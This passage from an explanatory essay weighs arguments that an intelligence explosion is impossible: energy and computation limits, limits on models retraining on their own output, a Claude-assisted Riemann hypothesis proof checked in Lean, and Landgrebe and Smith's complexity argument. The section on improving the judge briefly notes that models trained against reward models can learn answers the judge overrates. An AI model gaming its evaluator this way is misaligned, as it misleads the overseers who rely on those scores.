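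The paper contains no theorem about superintelligence. It derives equations for how the game changes and tests them on small simulated systems, one with just three binary variables. Lawrence lists gaps, including his assumption about the type of probability distribution, which he has not derived from the axioms. To reach a result about superintelligence, he would have to define intelligence inside the game, prove that a superintelligence needs something that is impossible in the game, and show that real AI systems are isolated in the same way as the game.

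Two later papers address the foundations. *The Origin of the Inaccessible Game* (2026) deals with the starting state, in which *H* should be zero although each variable is uncertain. Ordinary entropy does not allow this, because knowing the whole system means knowing every part of it. The paper instead uses the entropy from quantum physics, where two entangled particles can be fully known as a pair while each is completely uncertain by itself. In *The No Barber Principle*, Lawrence (2026) argues that the rules of a system with no outside referee should not allow free copying, because copying makes certain paradoxes of self-reference possible. He calls the arguments "informal, but suggestive". He applies the restriction to the basic rules of the game and not to whatever might emerge within it, so the arguments do not imply that a program cannot copy itself.

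In *Laplace's Gremlin and Irreducibility* (2026), Lawrence also discusses another demon, imagined by Pierre-Simon Laplace, which knows every force and the position of every particle and so can predict the whole future. He asks whether limits on knowing the laws, collecting the data or doing the calculation might lead to an impossibility theorem that rules out "demon-like intelligences", and answers, "I don't know". Such a theorem would rule out perfect prediction, but a machine could fall far short of that and still predict much better than people do.

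### Minds as engines

In *The Second Law of Thermodynamics, and Engines of Cognition*, Yudkowsky uses Maxwell's demon to describe minds in general. He considers a glass of warm water that could be in any of four states, and a demon that already knows which. The demon can use its knowledge to draw electricity from the water and leave ice behind, and each bit of knowledge yields at most kT ln 2 of work. Since nothing can gain such knowledge without increasing entropy elsewhere, Yudkowsky concludes that a mind is a kind of engine, which gives off waste heat if it is not perfectly efficient.

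He thinks it is only a matter of wording whether the demon dissipates energy when it observes or when it erases. The total over a full cycle is the same either way, but the difference matters for computers, because a reversible computer saves energy by not erasing information.

The minimum energy that knowledge requires is very small. A million books of a megabyte each hold 8×10^12 bits, which at the bound require about 2.3×10^-8 joules, roughly the energy a milligram of sand gains by falling two millimetres. The analogy with engines also suggests a limit on efficiency, not on size. An engineer cannot get more work from a litre of fuel than thermodynamics permits, but can build a larger engine and burn more.

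The same is true of the Cramér–Rao bound, a limit on learning that Lawrence says a superintelligence would violate. This theorem of statistics limits how precise an unbiased estimate can be, given the data. After 100 tosses of a fair coin, an unbiased estimate of its chance of landing heads will typically be off by at least five percentage points. After 10,000 tosses, the minimum typical error is half a point. More tosses allow a more precise estimate without violating the bound.

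### Whether energy runs out before a singularity

A limit on efficiency could still prevent an intelligence explosion if it took effect early enough. *Why the technological singularity by AGI may never happen*, a post on LessWrong, argues from two premises that exponential growth would probably break down before a singularity. The first, which the author considers 90% likely, is that Landauer's bound holds and reversible computers are impractical, so computing will always cost about one euro per 10^22 operations. The second, which the author considers about 80% likely, is that intelligence grows less than proportionally with computing power, partly because work cannot be divided perfectly among many processors and algorithms can improve only so far.

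The price in the first premise does not come from Landauer's bound. At 20 cents a kilowatt-hour, one euro buys 18 million joules, so each operation would use about 600,000 times the minimum energy needed to erase a bit. A commenter found a more serious gap in the argument. The premises show only that growth stops at some point, but the author needs to show that it stops before machines far surpass people. The commenter also noted that a computer equal to a brain could use 10,000 times as much power as the brain and still cost less to run than the minimum wage in many countries. It would draw 200 kilowatts, which would cost $10 an hour at five cents a kilowatt-hour.

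Stiefel and Coggan attempt the missing calculation. They estimate the power that a superintelligence would need by multiplying four numbers:

power = brain's power × inefficiency of computers × number of brains to match × margin of superiority

One estimate is that a machine would need about 8×10^24 watts to outdo all eight billion human brains. This assumes 12 watts per brain, an inefficiency factor of 2.7×10^13 and a margin of three. Outdoing only one person would take about 10^15 watts. The generating capacity of the United States is 1.2×10^12 watts.

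Nearly all of this comes from the second number, which Stiefel and Coggan based on a project that simulates the biology of mouse brain cells in great detail, scaled up to a human brain. Simulating a thing can take far more energy than doing what it does. A computer that modelled every electron in a pocket calculator would need enormous power to add two and two. Stiefel and Coggan answer that any machine as intelligent as a brain must do the same amount of computing as the brain, however it is built, and that simplified neurons will not be enough. They offer no proof, and AI already writes most of the new code at Anthropic without simulating any cell's chemistry. With computers as efficient as brains, their formula gives 288 gigawatts for a machine three times as capable as all of humanity, less than a quarter of American generating capacity. They say that superintelligence is impossible with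 present chips but not in principle.

Jacob Cannell makes a more careful case in *Brain Efficiency*. He estimates that brains are within about a factor of ten of the practical limit of efficiency for their size, and that the 2021 graphics chips used to train AI were within a factor of ten to a hundred. If he is right, there is little room for sudden growth. If brains were instead a million times less efficient than the limit, computers could improve a millionfold after matching them, and an intelligence explosion might compress that progress into a short time.

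Cannell's limit is much stricter than Landauer's. He assumes that a reliable switch must use about one electronvolt each time it switches, about 56 times the Landauer bound, and that wires lose energy along their whole length. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* objects that physics requires neither. A machine can recover much of the energy that holds a bit steady, and moving a bit has no minimum energy requirement, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy. Cannell's figure for multiplying two 8-bit numbers is about 6,000 electronvolts, whereas the reply puts the thermodynamic minimum below 0.32. Cannell answered that he meant conventional computers, and agreed that he should say so.

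Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, consulted two physicists who also doubted that brains are near the true bound. Jess Riedel thought it very unlikely that they are, according to the foundation's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020* (2020). In *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert January 23 2020* (2020), David Wolpert pointed to the complicated machinery that a neuron uses to send a single bit.

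Cannell's practical limit might still slow an explosion for as long as engineers keep building conventional chips. But it only concerns the energy used per operation, and better algorithms can also improve AI by getting more from each operation. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) accounts for this by assuming that a system's intelligence is at most α times the number of irreversible operations it performs, where α measures how much useful intelligence each one yields. Each unit of intelligence therefore requires at least (kT ln 2)/α joules. Doubling α halves this minimum, and Perrier sets no upper limit on α. The assumption is also open to doubt. Perrier defends it by arguing that planning merges possible histories and overwrites memories, but Bennett's result means that a computer can avoid both if it keeps a copy of its input.

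### The furthest limits

Quantum mechanics limits the speed of any computer, including a reversible one. A system with energy *E* can perform at most 2E/πħ operations a second, where *ħ* is the reduced Planck constant, about 1.05×10^-34 joule-seconds. Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, calculates that a one-kilogram "ultimate laptop" that devoted all the energy in its mass to computing could perform 5.4×10^50 operations a second, though he does not predict that anyone will build one. Dividing the work among more processors would not raise this total, because each would have less energy and run more slowly. The laptop's memory would also be finite, because a limited amount of energy in a limited space allows only so many distinct states.

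These limits rule out infinite ability in a finite time, the strongest of the five claims about the singularity. They also prevent any acceleration in computing speed from lasting forever. The efficiency of conventional chips could double about 25 times from Frontier's level before reaching Landauer's bound. Lloyd's laptop is about 108 doublings faster than Frontier, a gap that would take a little over two centuries to close at one doubling every two years. Machines that sped up the doublings would reach the limits sooner.

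But 25 doublings are a 34-million-fold improvement, and nothing in thermodynamics prevents machines from surpassing people before those doublings are complete. How much more capable a machine would become with 34 million times as much computing depends on its algorithms and what it has to learn from.

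## Whether a closed loop can produce new knowledge

An AI in a sealed room cannot work out today's weather in Lima by thought alone. Some critics draw a much wider conclusion. They argue that a machine learning from itself can no more gain knowledge than a sealed engine can gain energy, so machines cannot improve themselves into superintelligence. The argument has two premises:

1. A machine needs more information to become more capable.
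2. A machine that learns only from its own output gains no information.

Mathematicians have proved something very close to the second premise. The first premise is false under the definition of "information" used in their proofs, although it sounds obvious.

### What processing cannot add

The *data-processing inequality* is a theorem about second-hand knowledge. Let *M* be a fact about the world, *X* some data that depend on it, and *Y* anything that a person or machine computes from *X* without consulting *M* again. Then:

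I(M; Y) ≤ I(M; X)

Here *I* is *mutual information*, the average number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose a witness who is right nine times out of ten reports the result of a fair coin toss. The toss has one bit of uncertainty, and the report removes about 0.53 of it. No analysis of the report can raise that figure. A second, equally reliable witness, whose errors are independent of the first's, would raise it to about 0.74.

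In 1974 Leonid Levin proved similar "non-growth" results for single objects. He measured the information in an object by the length of the shortest program that prints it. Running a program on data can add no more information about another object than the program itself contains. Letting the program use random coin tosses barely helps, because the chance of gaining *k* bits by luck is roughly 2^-k, or about one in a million for 20 bits.

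Under both results, information can be lost but cannot increase, so they resemble the second law of thermodynamics more than the conservation of energy. They also supply two of the three things that the proof against perpetual motion needs: a quantity that cannot increase, and a boundary, which is the lack of further contact with *M*. They do not supply the third, which would be a proof that a self-improving machine needs the quantity to increase.

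William Dembski, a mathematician and a leading advocate of intelligent design, makes a broader claim that he calls the conservation of information. Mind Matters' *Information, Evolution & AI* summarizes an interview in which he explains it with an Easter egg hunt. If an egg is in one of 128 places, the answers to seven well-chosen yes-or-no questions are enough to find it. Dembski asks where the person giving the answers got them, and argues that finding a good guide is at least as hard as finding the egg. He likens this to the laws of energy and entropy, and concludes that natural selection could not have produced complex life unless some intelligence supplied the information first.

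His critics reply that the answers need not come from anyone who knows where the egg is. A child can follow the smell of chocolate, and in natural selection the answers come from the environment. The mathematician Olle Häggström and others have also objected that the averages in Dembski's formal work treat every possible pattern of clues as equally likely. If that were so, changing one gene would be as risky as scrambling all of them. The real world is more orderly, and a search can exploit that order without anyone having planned it.

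Even if Dembski were right about evolution, his principle would only require AI to get information from somewhere, and data and experiments provide it. In the interview, he calls AGI a myth for a different reason. He says Tesla's software needs billions of video frames to learn to drive, while people need far less. That is evidence that machines learn inefficiently, but engineers might make them more efficient.

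Eric Holloway, a computer engineer, applies the data-processing inequality to the singularity directly. His article, Mind Matters' *Will artificial intelligence design artificial super-intelligence?*, argues as follows:

1. Processing a dataset cannot increase its information about anything else.
2. AI is a form of processing, so more information requires more data.
3. If data are unlimited, the limit on AI is how fast computers can process them.
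4. Computers have become faster because transistors have shrunk, and transistors cannot shrink forever.
5. AI will therefore stop improving, or improve by less and less, and unlimited self-improvement is impossible.

Holloway's argument stops relying on the theorem at line 3, where he grants unlimited data. The rest depends on transistors, but companies can also process more data by building more chips or finding algorithms that learn more from each pass. Holloway compares the hope of a singularity to driving from Maryland towards Britain, which goes well until the driver reaches the Atlantic. He is right that steady progress does not prove that a singularity is reachable. But he suggests that the limit may be near, citing a 2016 report that silicon transistors might shrink for only five more years. AI has continued to improve since those five years ended.

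### Training a model on its own output

Zenil (2026), in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs*, gives a more exact version of the argument. It concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots, which learn to predict the next piece of a text. Zenil considers a series of models, each of which trains on a mixture:

training data = α × real data + (1 − α) × the previous model's output

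In a *closed loop*, α is zero and nothing independent checks the output. If a model could write an unlimited amount of text and its successor could fit that text perfectly, the two models would be identical, so the series would neither improve nor decline. For example, a model that gives "cat" a 3% chance writes "cat" 3% of the time, and the next model learns to give it 3%.

Real training uses a finite sample, which reduces variety. Diversity can be measured as the chance that two randomly chosen outputs differ. If each new model copies the frequencies in a sample of *N* outputs from the previous model, each round removes on average 1/*N* of the remaining diversity. With samples of 100, half the diversity is gone after 69 rounds. An output the model produces once in a thousand times has a 90% chance of being absent from a sample of 100, and once it disappears, nothing in the loop can bring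 it back. Biologists call the same process in small populations genetic drift.

The formula also implies that large samples lose diversity very slowly. With a million outputs per round, losing half the diversity would take about 690,000 rounds. Diversity is also a poor measure of ability, since a chess player who stops blundering plays a narrower range of moves. The problem with plain self-imitation is that it doesn't favour good moves over blunders.

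Experimenters found that models could deteriorate much sooner than this. In 2023 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained language models and other generative models on the output of earlier ones, generation after generation. The models quickly lost diversity, starting with the rarest kinds of data. People now call this *model collapse*.

Later work looked at how to prevent it. In *Entropy-Reservoir Bregman Projection*, Jingwei Chen (2025) repeatedly trained a small language model on its own text. When the model chose words with some randomness, it kept part of its variety but became much worse at predicting real text. Making real text 10% of the training data kept the writing varied and the predictions good. Chen also proved that variety stays above a minimum if the share of outside material never falls below some fixed level and the training errors are small enough. The outside material could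 even be random noise, because the theorem guarantees only variety, not truth.

Under ideal conditions, the share of real data can shrink towards zero and still be enough. Suppose that the models fit their training data perfectly. Each round then multiplies the remaining error by 1 − α, and the outcome depends on how fast α shrinks. Zenil compares two schedules, in which *t* counts the rounds from zero:

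| Share of real data | First three shares | Error left after each | Error left in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/(t+2) | 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 | 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 | None |
| 1/(t+2)² | 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 | 3/4, 2/3, 5/8 | 1/2 |

The shares of real data in the first schedule add up to infinity, so the loop needs less real data each round but an unlimited amount in total. In the second schedule, the shares add up to only about 0.64, so half the original error remains permanently.

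Perfect fitting is a generous assumption. If every round adds a random error of the same typical size, the variance of the accumulated error keeps growing under the first schedule, about a third as fast as it would with no correction. A constant 10% share of real data would hold the variance at about five times what a single round adds, so developers whose training is noisy have a good reason to keep the share fixed.

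Zenil has since withdrawn two of his stronger claims. In the first version of the paper, he argued that models must degenerate as the share of real data approaches zero, and that some methods escape the data-processing inequality because they search for short programs that could have produced the data. In the revised version, *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, he accepts that a vanishing share of real data can be enough to prevent this degeneration, and that program search creates no information either. He now applies his mathematics only to the loops he describes. He still denies that models retraining on their own text amount to an intelligence explosion, but he accepts that a future system might add what is missing.

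A closed loop can also improve for a while before it stalls. In a method called R-Zero, one model writes mathematics questions and another answers each of them several times. The most common answer counts as correct, even if it is wrong, and the second model is trained to give that answer. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, ran R-Zero for 15 rounds on a fairly small model. Its accuracy on separate test questions peaked at round 4, and a clear decline began at round 9.

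Wang and colleagues also measured how much new material each round contained. They trained a small model on the previous round's text and recorded how much worse it predicted the new text than the old. The difference reached zero at round 3, just before accuracy peaked, and they report the same pattern in five other methods. Developers can use this measure to stop before accuracy falls, but it does not prolong the improvement.

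Voting can explain both the gain and the stall. Suppose a model chooses between two answers, is right 60% of the time, and makes each attempt independently. The majority of 11 attempts will be right about 75% of the time, so training on the majority answer helps. On a question the model gets right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 25% of the time, and training on it makes the model worse. Once the model always gives its majority answer, another vote changes nothing. The early gain came from knowledge that the model already had but used unreliably.

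### Getting more out of the same facts

A machine can therefore become more capable without gaining information in the mathematical sense. The definition of pi determines its billionth digit, so a computer that prints the digit adds no information, but the digit can still be useful. Similarly, if a safe opens to one number out of a trillion and its owner publishes the program that checks the number, the program's text already determines the answer. A thief who finds the number by trying every possibility gains no information in Levin's sense, but can now open the safe.

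The theorems don't account for how long it takes to work something out. Much of what people call intelligence is the ability to work things out in the time available, and a faster or cleverer search increases that ability even if the facts stay the same.

Zenil demonstrates this with bit sequences generated by hidden rules. His programs saw only the first 16 bits and had to predict the next 64. One method searched a list of possible rules and averaged the predictions of those that fitted the 16 bits. When it could search the longest rules on the list, it was right 75% of the time. A small neural network trained on the same bits was right 54% of the time, little better than guessing. The comparison favors the search method, because its list always included the right rule, and such a list is valuable prior knowledge. But longer searches improved the predictions without any new observations.

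Games are the best-known example. In 2017 DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, given the rules but no human games, and beat Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs. Everything it learned about good play follows from rules that fit on a page.

AlphaZero supplied its own data, but the winner of each game was determined by rules it could not change. *Grounding* is correction of this kind from outside a model's own output. It can come from an experiment, a proof checker, the rules of a game or a software test. For example, if a model rewrites a program to make it faster, timing the new version shows whether it is faster.

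In the first version of his paper, Zenil accepted the example of AlphaZero but argued that such a loop needs a perfect judge, which exists only in formal settings such as games. That requirement is too strict. Suppose a model answers half of its questions correctly, and a judge accepts 80% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones. Of the accepted answers, 80% are right, so they are better training examples than the model's average output. An imperfect judge does harm when it always accepts the same kind of mistake, because the model then learns to make that mistake.

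In a second experiment with hidden rules, Zenil compared three loops over 14 rounds. The closed loop added its own predictions to the evidence and ended with 54% accuracy. A second loop received one true bit each round, from a random position, and reached 99%. The third received the true bit at the position it was least certain about, and it reached 100% and found the rule sooner. Each loop agreed with all the evidence it had accepted, so a check for internal consistency would not have revealed that the closed loop had learned nothing. But the true bits were new data, not just verdicts on the program's guesses, so the experiment shows more about the value of observation than about the value of a judge.

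The wider literature suggests that self-improvement depends heavily on what judges the model's output. Chen and colleagues rank these judges from formal checkers at the top to a model's opinion of its own work at the bottom, and find that the strongest demonstrations of self-improvement use judges at the top. They cite work showing that language models mostly fail to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and sometimes make it worse. In a study of literary translation with nine models, revision improved fluency and style more than faithfulness to the original.

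In 2024 Tom Schaul, a researcher at Google DeepMind, set out three conditions under which a system closed to outside data could master a skill. It needs informative feedback that matches the intended goal, a wide enough range of experience, and enough computing capacity. Chess meets all three conditions, but in most other fields the feedback is the hardest to get.

These replies do not refute the revised version of Zenil's argument, but they reduce what it can rule out. He would accept as a counterexample a model that kept making verified discoveries in changing fields without independent evaluation or an equivalent. But he also holds that a neural network that learned to build and test explanations would already have the missing part, so he could describe almost any success as an exception. This leaves only the true claim that a loop with nothing to correct its errors will not correct them,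 and few developers would build such a loop on purpose.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. It concerns how closely the number of primes below a given size follows a simple formula. *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports his statement that he found the proof while working with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof would fill more than 250,000 pages, so he published it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

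The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof a day later. (Mathlib is a shared library of mathematics written in Lean.) Their members had established four things:

1. The library's version of the hypothesis means what mathematicians mean by it. Experts had already checked this with care.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and produced the same proof file.
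3. The code proves that exact statement. Two independent tools compared the two.
4. Every step is valid. Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

Two of the checkers come with a proof of their own, which takes set theory for granted, that they cannot accept a false proof.

The hypothesis follows from the axioms of mathematics, so its proof added almost no information in Levin's sense. But mathematicians had failed to find a proof for more than 160 years. If a theorem about information is consistent with a machine helping to produce such a result, it cannot show that machines never produce new knowledge.

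The loop that led to the proof was far from closed, though. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a *Quanta* report that Alpöge spent months guiding Claude, and that one number theorist saw most of the last 50 years of number theory in the argument. Because Claude had human mathematics to build on and an expert to steer it, the case does not show that a machine could have produced the proof alone. But the checkers accepted the proof before anyone understood it, so the judge need not be a person who follows the argument.

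*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky's view that the same methods should work for anything with a definite test, and that this unfortunately includes "make AI better at making AI". Parts of AI research do have definite tests, such as how fast a program runs or how well a model predicts text it has not seen. But it is much harder to test whether a new model is a better researcher, because the value of good research can take months to become clear.

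### When the judge must improve too

AlphaZero learned chess under fixed rules, and Alpöge and Claude worked to Lean's fixed standard of proof. Good's ultraintelligent machine would have to surpass people at every intellectual activity, including ones without a fixed test, such as judging whether an explanation is good. The standard itself might eventually have to improve. Chen and colleagues consider closed loops that rewrite their own definition of "better" the most consequential.

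Developers can train the judge too. They already train *reward models* to predict which answers people would prefer, then use them to train other models. But a model trained this way can learn to produce answers that the judge overrates. If the judge also learns from that model's output, the two may agree more and more without either improving. R-Zero had a similar weakness, since it judged a model by a vote among that model's own answers.

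Using a different model as the judge helps only if the two models make different mistakes. Zenil tested 26 versions of language models from five families on simple sequences of digits, and compared how they departed from a set of ideal predictors. The departures were more alike within a family (a correlation of 0.47) than between families (0.29). He calls this exploratory, because he chose the test after an earlier one had found no difference between families. If the result holds up, developers should be wary of using a model from the same family as the judge.

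A judge can itself improve, however. Early makers of thermometers had no perfect thermometer to compare theirs with, so they used melting ice and boiling water as fixed points. Better instruments later showed that the boiling point varies with air pressure. An AI that predicts which research ideas will work could improve in the same way if its developers carried out a small random sample of the ideas in full and trained it on the results. Zenil's general condition is that a system may revise its tests as long as the revisions are still checked against something it cannot rewrite to guarantee success.

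Meeting that condition takes time and resources. If the judge depends on new results from full-scale experiments, it can improve only as fast as those experiments finish. That could slow an intelligence explosion considerably but does not make one impossible. The machine might also learn to choose more informative experiments, as Zenil's program did when it queried the bit whose predicted value was least certain.

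A system with a reliable judge still needs a way to choose what to work on. Chen and colleagues treat this choice as a separate problem, because their ranking of judges applies only once somebody has decided what is worth judging. Mathematicians had agreed that the Riemann hypothesis mattered long before Alpöge and Claude began. A system working without people would have to choose its own problems, and it could not use a proof checker to decide which theorems are worth proving.

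## The argument that human intelligence cannot be modelled

Landgrebe and Smith argue that nobody can build a machine even as intelligent as a person, and that a singularity is therefore impossible however much electricity, data or outside checking people supply. Limits on energy and on closed loops, by contrast, still allow machines more intelligent than any person.

### The argument step by step

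Landgrebe and Smith define an AGI as an AI that either matches human intelligence or copes with the problems of the human world about as well as people do. In simplified form, their argument against it runs:

- A1: An AGI requires technology at least about as intelligent as people.
- A2: The only way to engineer such technology is to emulate the human neurocognitive system (roughly, the brain and nervous system) in software.
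- B1: Emulating a system in software requires a mathematical model that predicts the system's behaviour.
- B2: Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
- B3: The human neurocognitive system is a complex system.
- B4: Therefore nobody can emulate it in software.
- C: Therefore an AGI is impossible.

They then extend the argument to the singularity:

- D1: A singularity requires an AI that can engineer a machine more intelligent than itself.
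- D2: At least at first, that AI would need help from people, and would have to persuade them to pursue a series of very complicated goals.
- D3: Only an AGI could achieve such goals.
- D4: Therefore a singularity requires an AGI.
- E: Therefore a singularity is impossible.

The conclusions follow from the premises, so a critic has to find a false premise. Landgrebe and Smith apply their conclusion to any AI software anyone might ever invent. They add that no machine will reach even a crow's general ability.

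In an earlier paper, *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, Landgrebe and Smith (2019) argued that no mathematical model can capture how people behave in dialogue. They concluded that no program can reproduce this behaviour, which an AGI would have to do. Their book extends the reasoning to the whole nervous system.

### Turbulence and other complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith call a system a *logic system* if explicit equations can capture its behaviour. USI's *The mathematical limitations of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), a Swiss university's account of a seminar with them, gives the motion of the planets and a combustion engine as examples. The climate, the stock market and living things, by contrast, are *complex systems*. A language model with billions of adjustable numbers is complicated, but in this sense it is still a logic system rather than a complex one.

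In a review on Philosophie.ch, the philosopher Jonathan Simon lists the seven features that the book attributes to complex systems:

- The system gains and loses parts over time, and even kinds of parts.
- Different kinds of parts interact in different ways, whereas every planet follows the same law of gravity.
- Several of the basic forces of physics act in it together.
- It is *non-ergodic*, meaning that averages over its possible states do not predict the path it will take.
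- A supply of energy keeps it from settling down.
- The boundary between the system and its surroundings keeps shifting.
- It is chaotic, so tiny differences at the start can become large ones later.

Turbulence is one of the book's main examples. Water runs smoothly from a tap when the flow is slow, but at faster flows it breaks into eddies and then smaller eddies, in a pattern that never quite repeats. Landgrebe and Smith accept that turbulent water obeys the laws of physics, but argue that people cannot use those laws to calculate what it will do. Rapaport (2024), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, quotes their remark that turbulence is one of the very simplest sorts of complex system. Landgrebe and Smith reason that if people cannot model turbulence mathematically, they have no chance of modelling a brain.

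Chaos explains much of the difficulty. If the errors in a forecast double every day, an error that starts at a thousandth of the size of the thing being forecast will be as large as that thing in about ten days. Measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more accurately extends the forecast by only another ten days.

But chaos does not prevent every kind of prediction. In 1941 the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov published two papers on turbulence. Landgrebe and Smith write that scientists later gave up the hopes these papers had raised. Kolmogorov could not predict individual eddies, but his formula for how energy divides among eddies of different sizes fits measurements well, though not perfectly. Engineers can likewise estimate the drag on a wing without tracking each eddy.

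### How good a model has to be

The argument therefore depends on what a model of the brain would have to predict. Forecasters cannot say weeks ahead where a particular hurricane will reach land, but they can simulate hurricanes that form, spin and weaken much as real ones do. Simon suspects that premise B2 rules out only models that predict what a particular system will do. It might be impossible to copy one person's brain so exactly that the copy went on to think the same thoughts. An AGI, however, would only have to be another system with human-level intelligence, and two intelligent systems can think different thoughts, as identical twins do.

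In a passage that Rapaport quotes, Landgrebe and Smith say that even an approximation of a complex system must fail because its results will "deviate exponentially from reality". This is a serious problem for a weather forecast, which has to match the actual weather, but an artificial mind does not have to match any particular person's future behaviour.

Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at the same university as Smith, accuses them of demanding a perfect emulation when an imperfect one might be enough. They have answered that their argument does not depend on perfection. They say nobody knows how to emulate intelligence at any level of exactness, even the intelligence of a parrot that solves an unfamiliar problem on its first attempt.

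Biology gives Landgrebe and Smith some support. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023) points out that biologists had mapped all the connections between the neurons of one species of roundworm, which has only 302 of them, but nobody could yet model its behaviour. This is good evidence that nervous systems are hard to model, but weaker evidence for their claim that modelling them is mathematically impossible, like solving the halting problem.

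Mathematicians proved that no program can solve the halting problem by assuming that one does and deriving a contradiction. Rapaport objects that Landgrebe and Smith offer no proof of this kind. At most, they show that nobody now knows how to model complex systems, and they infer that nobody ever will. Their 2026 paper has the same gap, because they start from the limits of "the mathematics available to science" and conclude that no computer program can reproduce what complex systems do.

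The division between logic systems and complex systems is also less sharp than it must be for the argument to hold. The mathematician John Conway's Game of Life runs on a grid of squares that are each "alive" or "dead". A short rule about neighbouring squares determines the next state of each one. Anyone can work out the next step, but no program can tell for every starting pattern whether it will eventually die out. A system with simple, explicit rules can therefore be impossible to predict in general.

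Simon argues that such programs, and perhaps neural networks during training, have all seven features of a complex system. He also notes that researchers disagree about how chaotic a healthy brain is. Landgrebe and Smith reply that a program can produce output resembling that of a complex system without being one. But if so, a program that is not a complex system might also produce output resembling a person's, and premise B2 would not rule that out.

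### Copying the brain or matching what it does

Premise A2 holds that engineers must emulate the human neurocognitive system. Rapaport distinguishes emulation from simulation, which is less demanding. In his terms, two programs *simulate* each other if they give the same output for the same input, as when they alphabetize a list of names by different methods. To *emulate* the other, a program must also follow its method. Two systems that give the same outputs are *functionally equivalent*, whatever happens inside them.

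He thinks most AI researchers want functional equivalence. People also vary, so a machine would only have to perform somewhere within the human range. Landgrebe and Smith define emulation as imitating behaviour, which might seem to include functional equivalence, but they also write that explaining or predicting how the mind depends on the body would require understanding every cell that contributes to consciousness. That standard makes sense for copying the brain, but an engineer who wants a machine to translate a letter does not need to meet it.

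Landgrebe and Smith (2023) say in *Why machines do not understand* that computers can emulate the mind only partially, as a forecast partially emulates the weather. The comparison works less well for abilities such as translation, because a simulated translator produces a real translation, while a simulated storm produces no real rain.

Flight is the usual counterexample to A2. Aeroplanes do not have feathers or flap their wings, yet they fly faster than birds. Rapaport quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin: "We still don't understand feathers, but we can fly."

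Landgrebe and Smith argue that engineers can design a device to meet a requirement only if they have a mathematical model that predicts whether it will. Aircraft designers have equations for lift, but nobody has such equations for intelligence. They reject artificial evolution on the same grounds, because nobody can model how evolution works. They also consider surgically improved brains and deny that people can engineer any new kind of biological intelligence.

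The history of flight does not fit this answer well. The Wright brothers relied heavily on measurements, testing up to 200 small wing shapes in a wind tunnel in 1901. They flew in 1903, 15 years before Ludwig Prandtl published a practical theory for calculating the lift of a complete wing. They also flew through turbulent air whose movements nobody could compute. Natural selection produced intelligent animals without any equations, so intelligence does not always need a model to arise.

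### Training a machine without understanding the brain

Neural networks are the clearest challenge to premise B1, the claim that software needs a predictive model of the system it emulates. Nobody can write down the rules by which a brain recognizes a handwritten 7. Programmers can still build a network that recognizes one:

1. They set up a large formula with many adjustable numbers, which at first gives useless answers.
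2. They give it a picture of a digit for which they already have the right answer.
3. A training program measures the error and works out whether raising or lowering each number would reduce it.
4. The program changes all the numbers slightly, then repeats the process with many other pictures.

The programmers need examples and a way to measure error, but they don't need to know how the brain does the task or what a brain will do next. They may not understand how the finished network does it either. Astral Codex Ten points out that people routinely build things they don't understand. The reviewer suggests that the book may therefore bear less on whether intelligent machines are possible than on whether anyone can guarantee their safety.

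Landgrebe and Smith call a trained network an "implicit mathematical model" produced from data. In that sense, B1 is true of networks, because the network is the model. But B2 then has to mean that no amount of training can produce a network that behaves as intelligently as a person, which the difficulty of computing turbulent flow does not establish.

They also argue that language varies too much for any set of training data to cover. At the seminar that USI describes, Smith said that the examples a system learns from must vary as much as the cases it will have to handle later. If each remark in a conversation allows a thousand sensible replies, there are a trillion possible conversations after four replies, so no collection of examples could include them all.

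Chess also has far more possible games than anyone could record, but AlphaZero learned to play well from a tiny fraction of them, because new positions shared patterns with those it had already seen. The number of possible cases matters less than how much they have in common. Landgrebe and Smith reply that games like chess have fixed rules, whereas the patterns of conversation keep changing. Changing patterns make learning harder, but a child still learns to talk from a limited number of examples, and a current language model can use a word that its user invented a moment earlier.

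A related dispute is about how reliable a machine must be. Rapaport quotes Landgrebe and Smith as saying that self-driving cars need the reliability of a mathematical proof, which is impossible where complex systems are involved. He replies that people are imperfect drivers, and that a car need only be as safe as they are. Waymo's self-driving cars have carried the public in Phoenix with no one at the wheel since 2020, even though no such proof exists for city traffic.

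Simon makes a similar point about storms and stock markets. People have no accurate models of either, so if coping with them requires accurate models, people do not cope. If rough models are enough, a computer may be able to cope using rough models too. Landgrebe and Smith respond that Simon is refuting an argument they never made, since they do not think the brain works by computing models. Even if they are right about the brain, that does not show that a machine using rough models would do worse.

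### Philosophers who accept the argument

Several philosophers find the argument convincing. In an endorsement on the publisher's page for the second edition of Landgrebe and Smith's book, Robert Hanna calls the book "formally airtight". The argument is valid in form, but its critics doubt the premises.

Fjelland (2024), in *Computers will not acquire general intelligence*, agrees that nobody can model even a primitive single-celled organism, in which more than 100,000 biomolecules interact. He also repeats the book's example of a pause in conversation. How long a speaker should wait depends on whether the occasion is a memorial dinner or a cocktail party, on the other person's social standing, and on whether that person has just looked at a phone. No separate rule for pauses can work, because choosing how long to wait depends on understanding the whole situation.

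Fjelland adds that a computer is not in the world as a person is, so it cannot in principle distinguish an object from a representation of it. He concludes that chatbots will always be unreliable. This argument applies to chatbots that have little contact with their surroundings. It is weaker against a machine with cameras or tools, which can compare its description of an object with the object itself.

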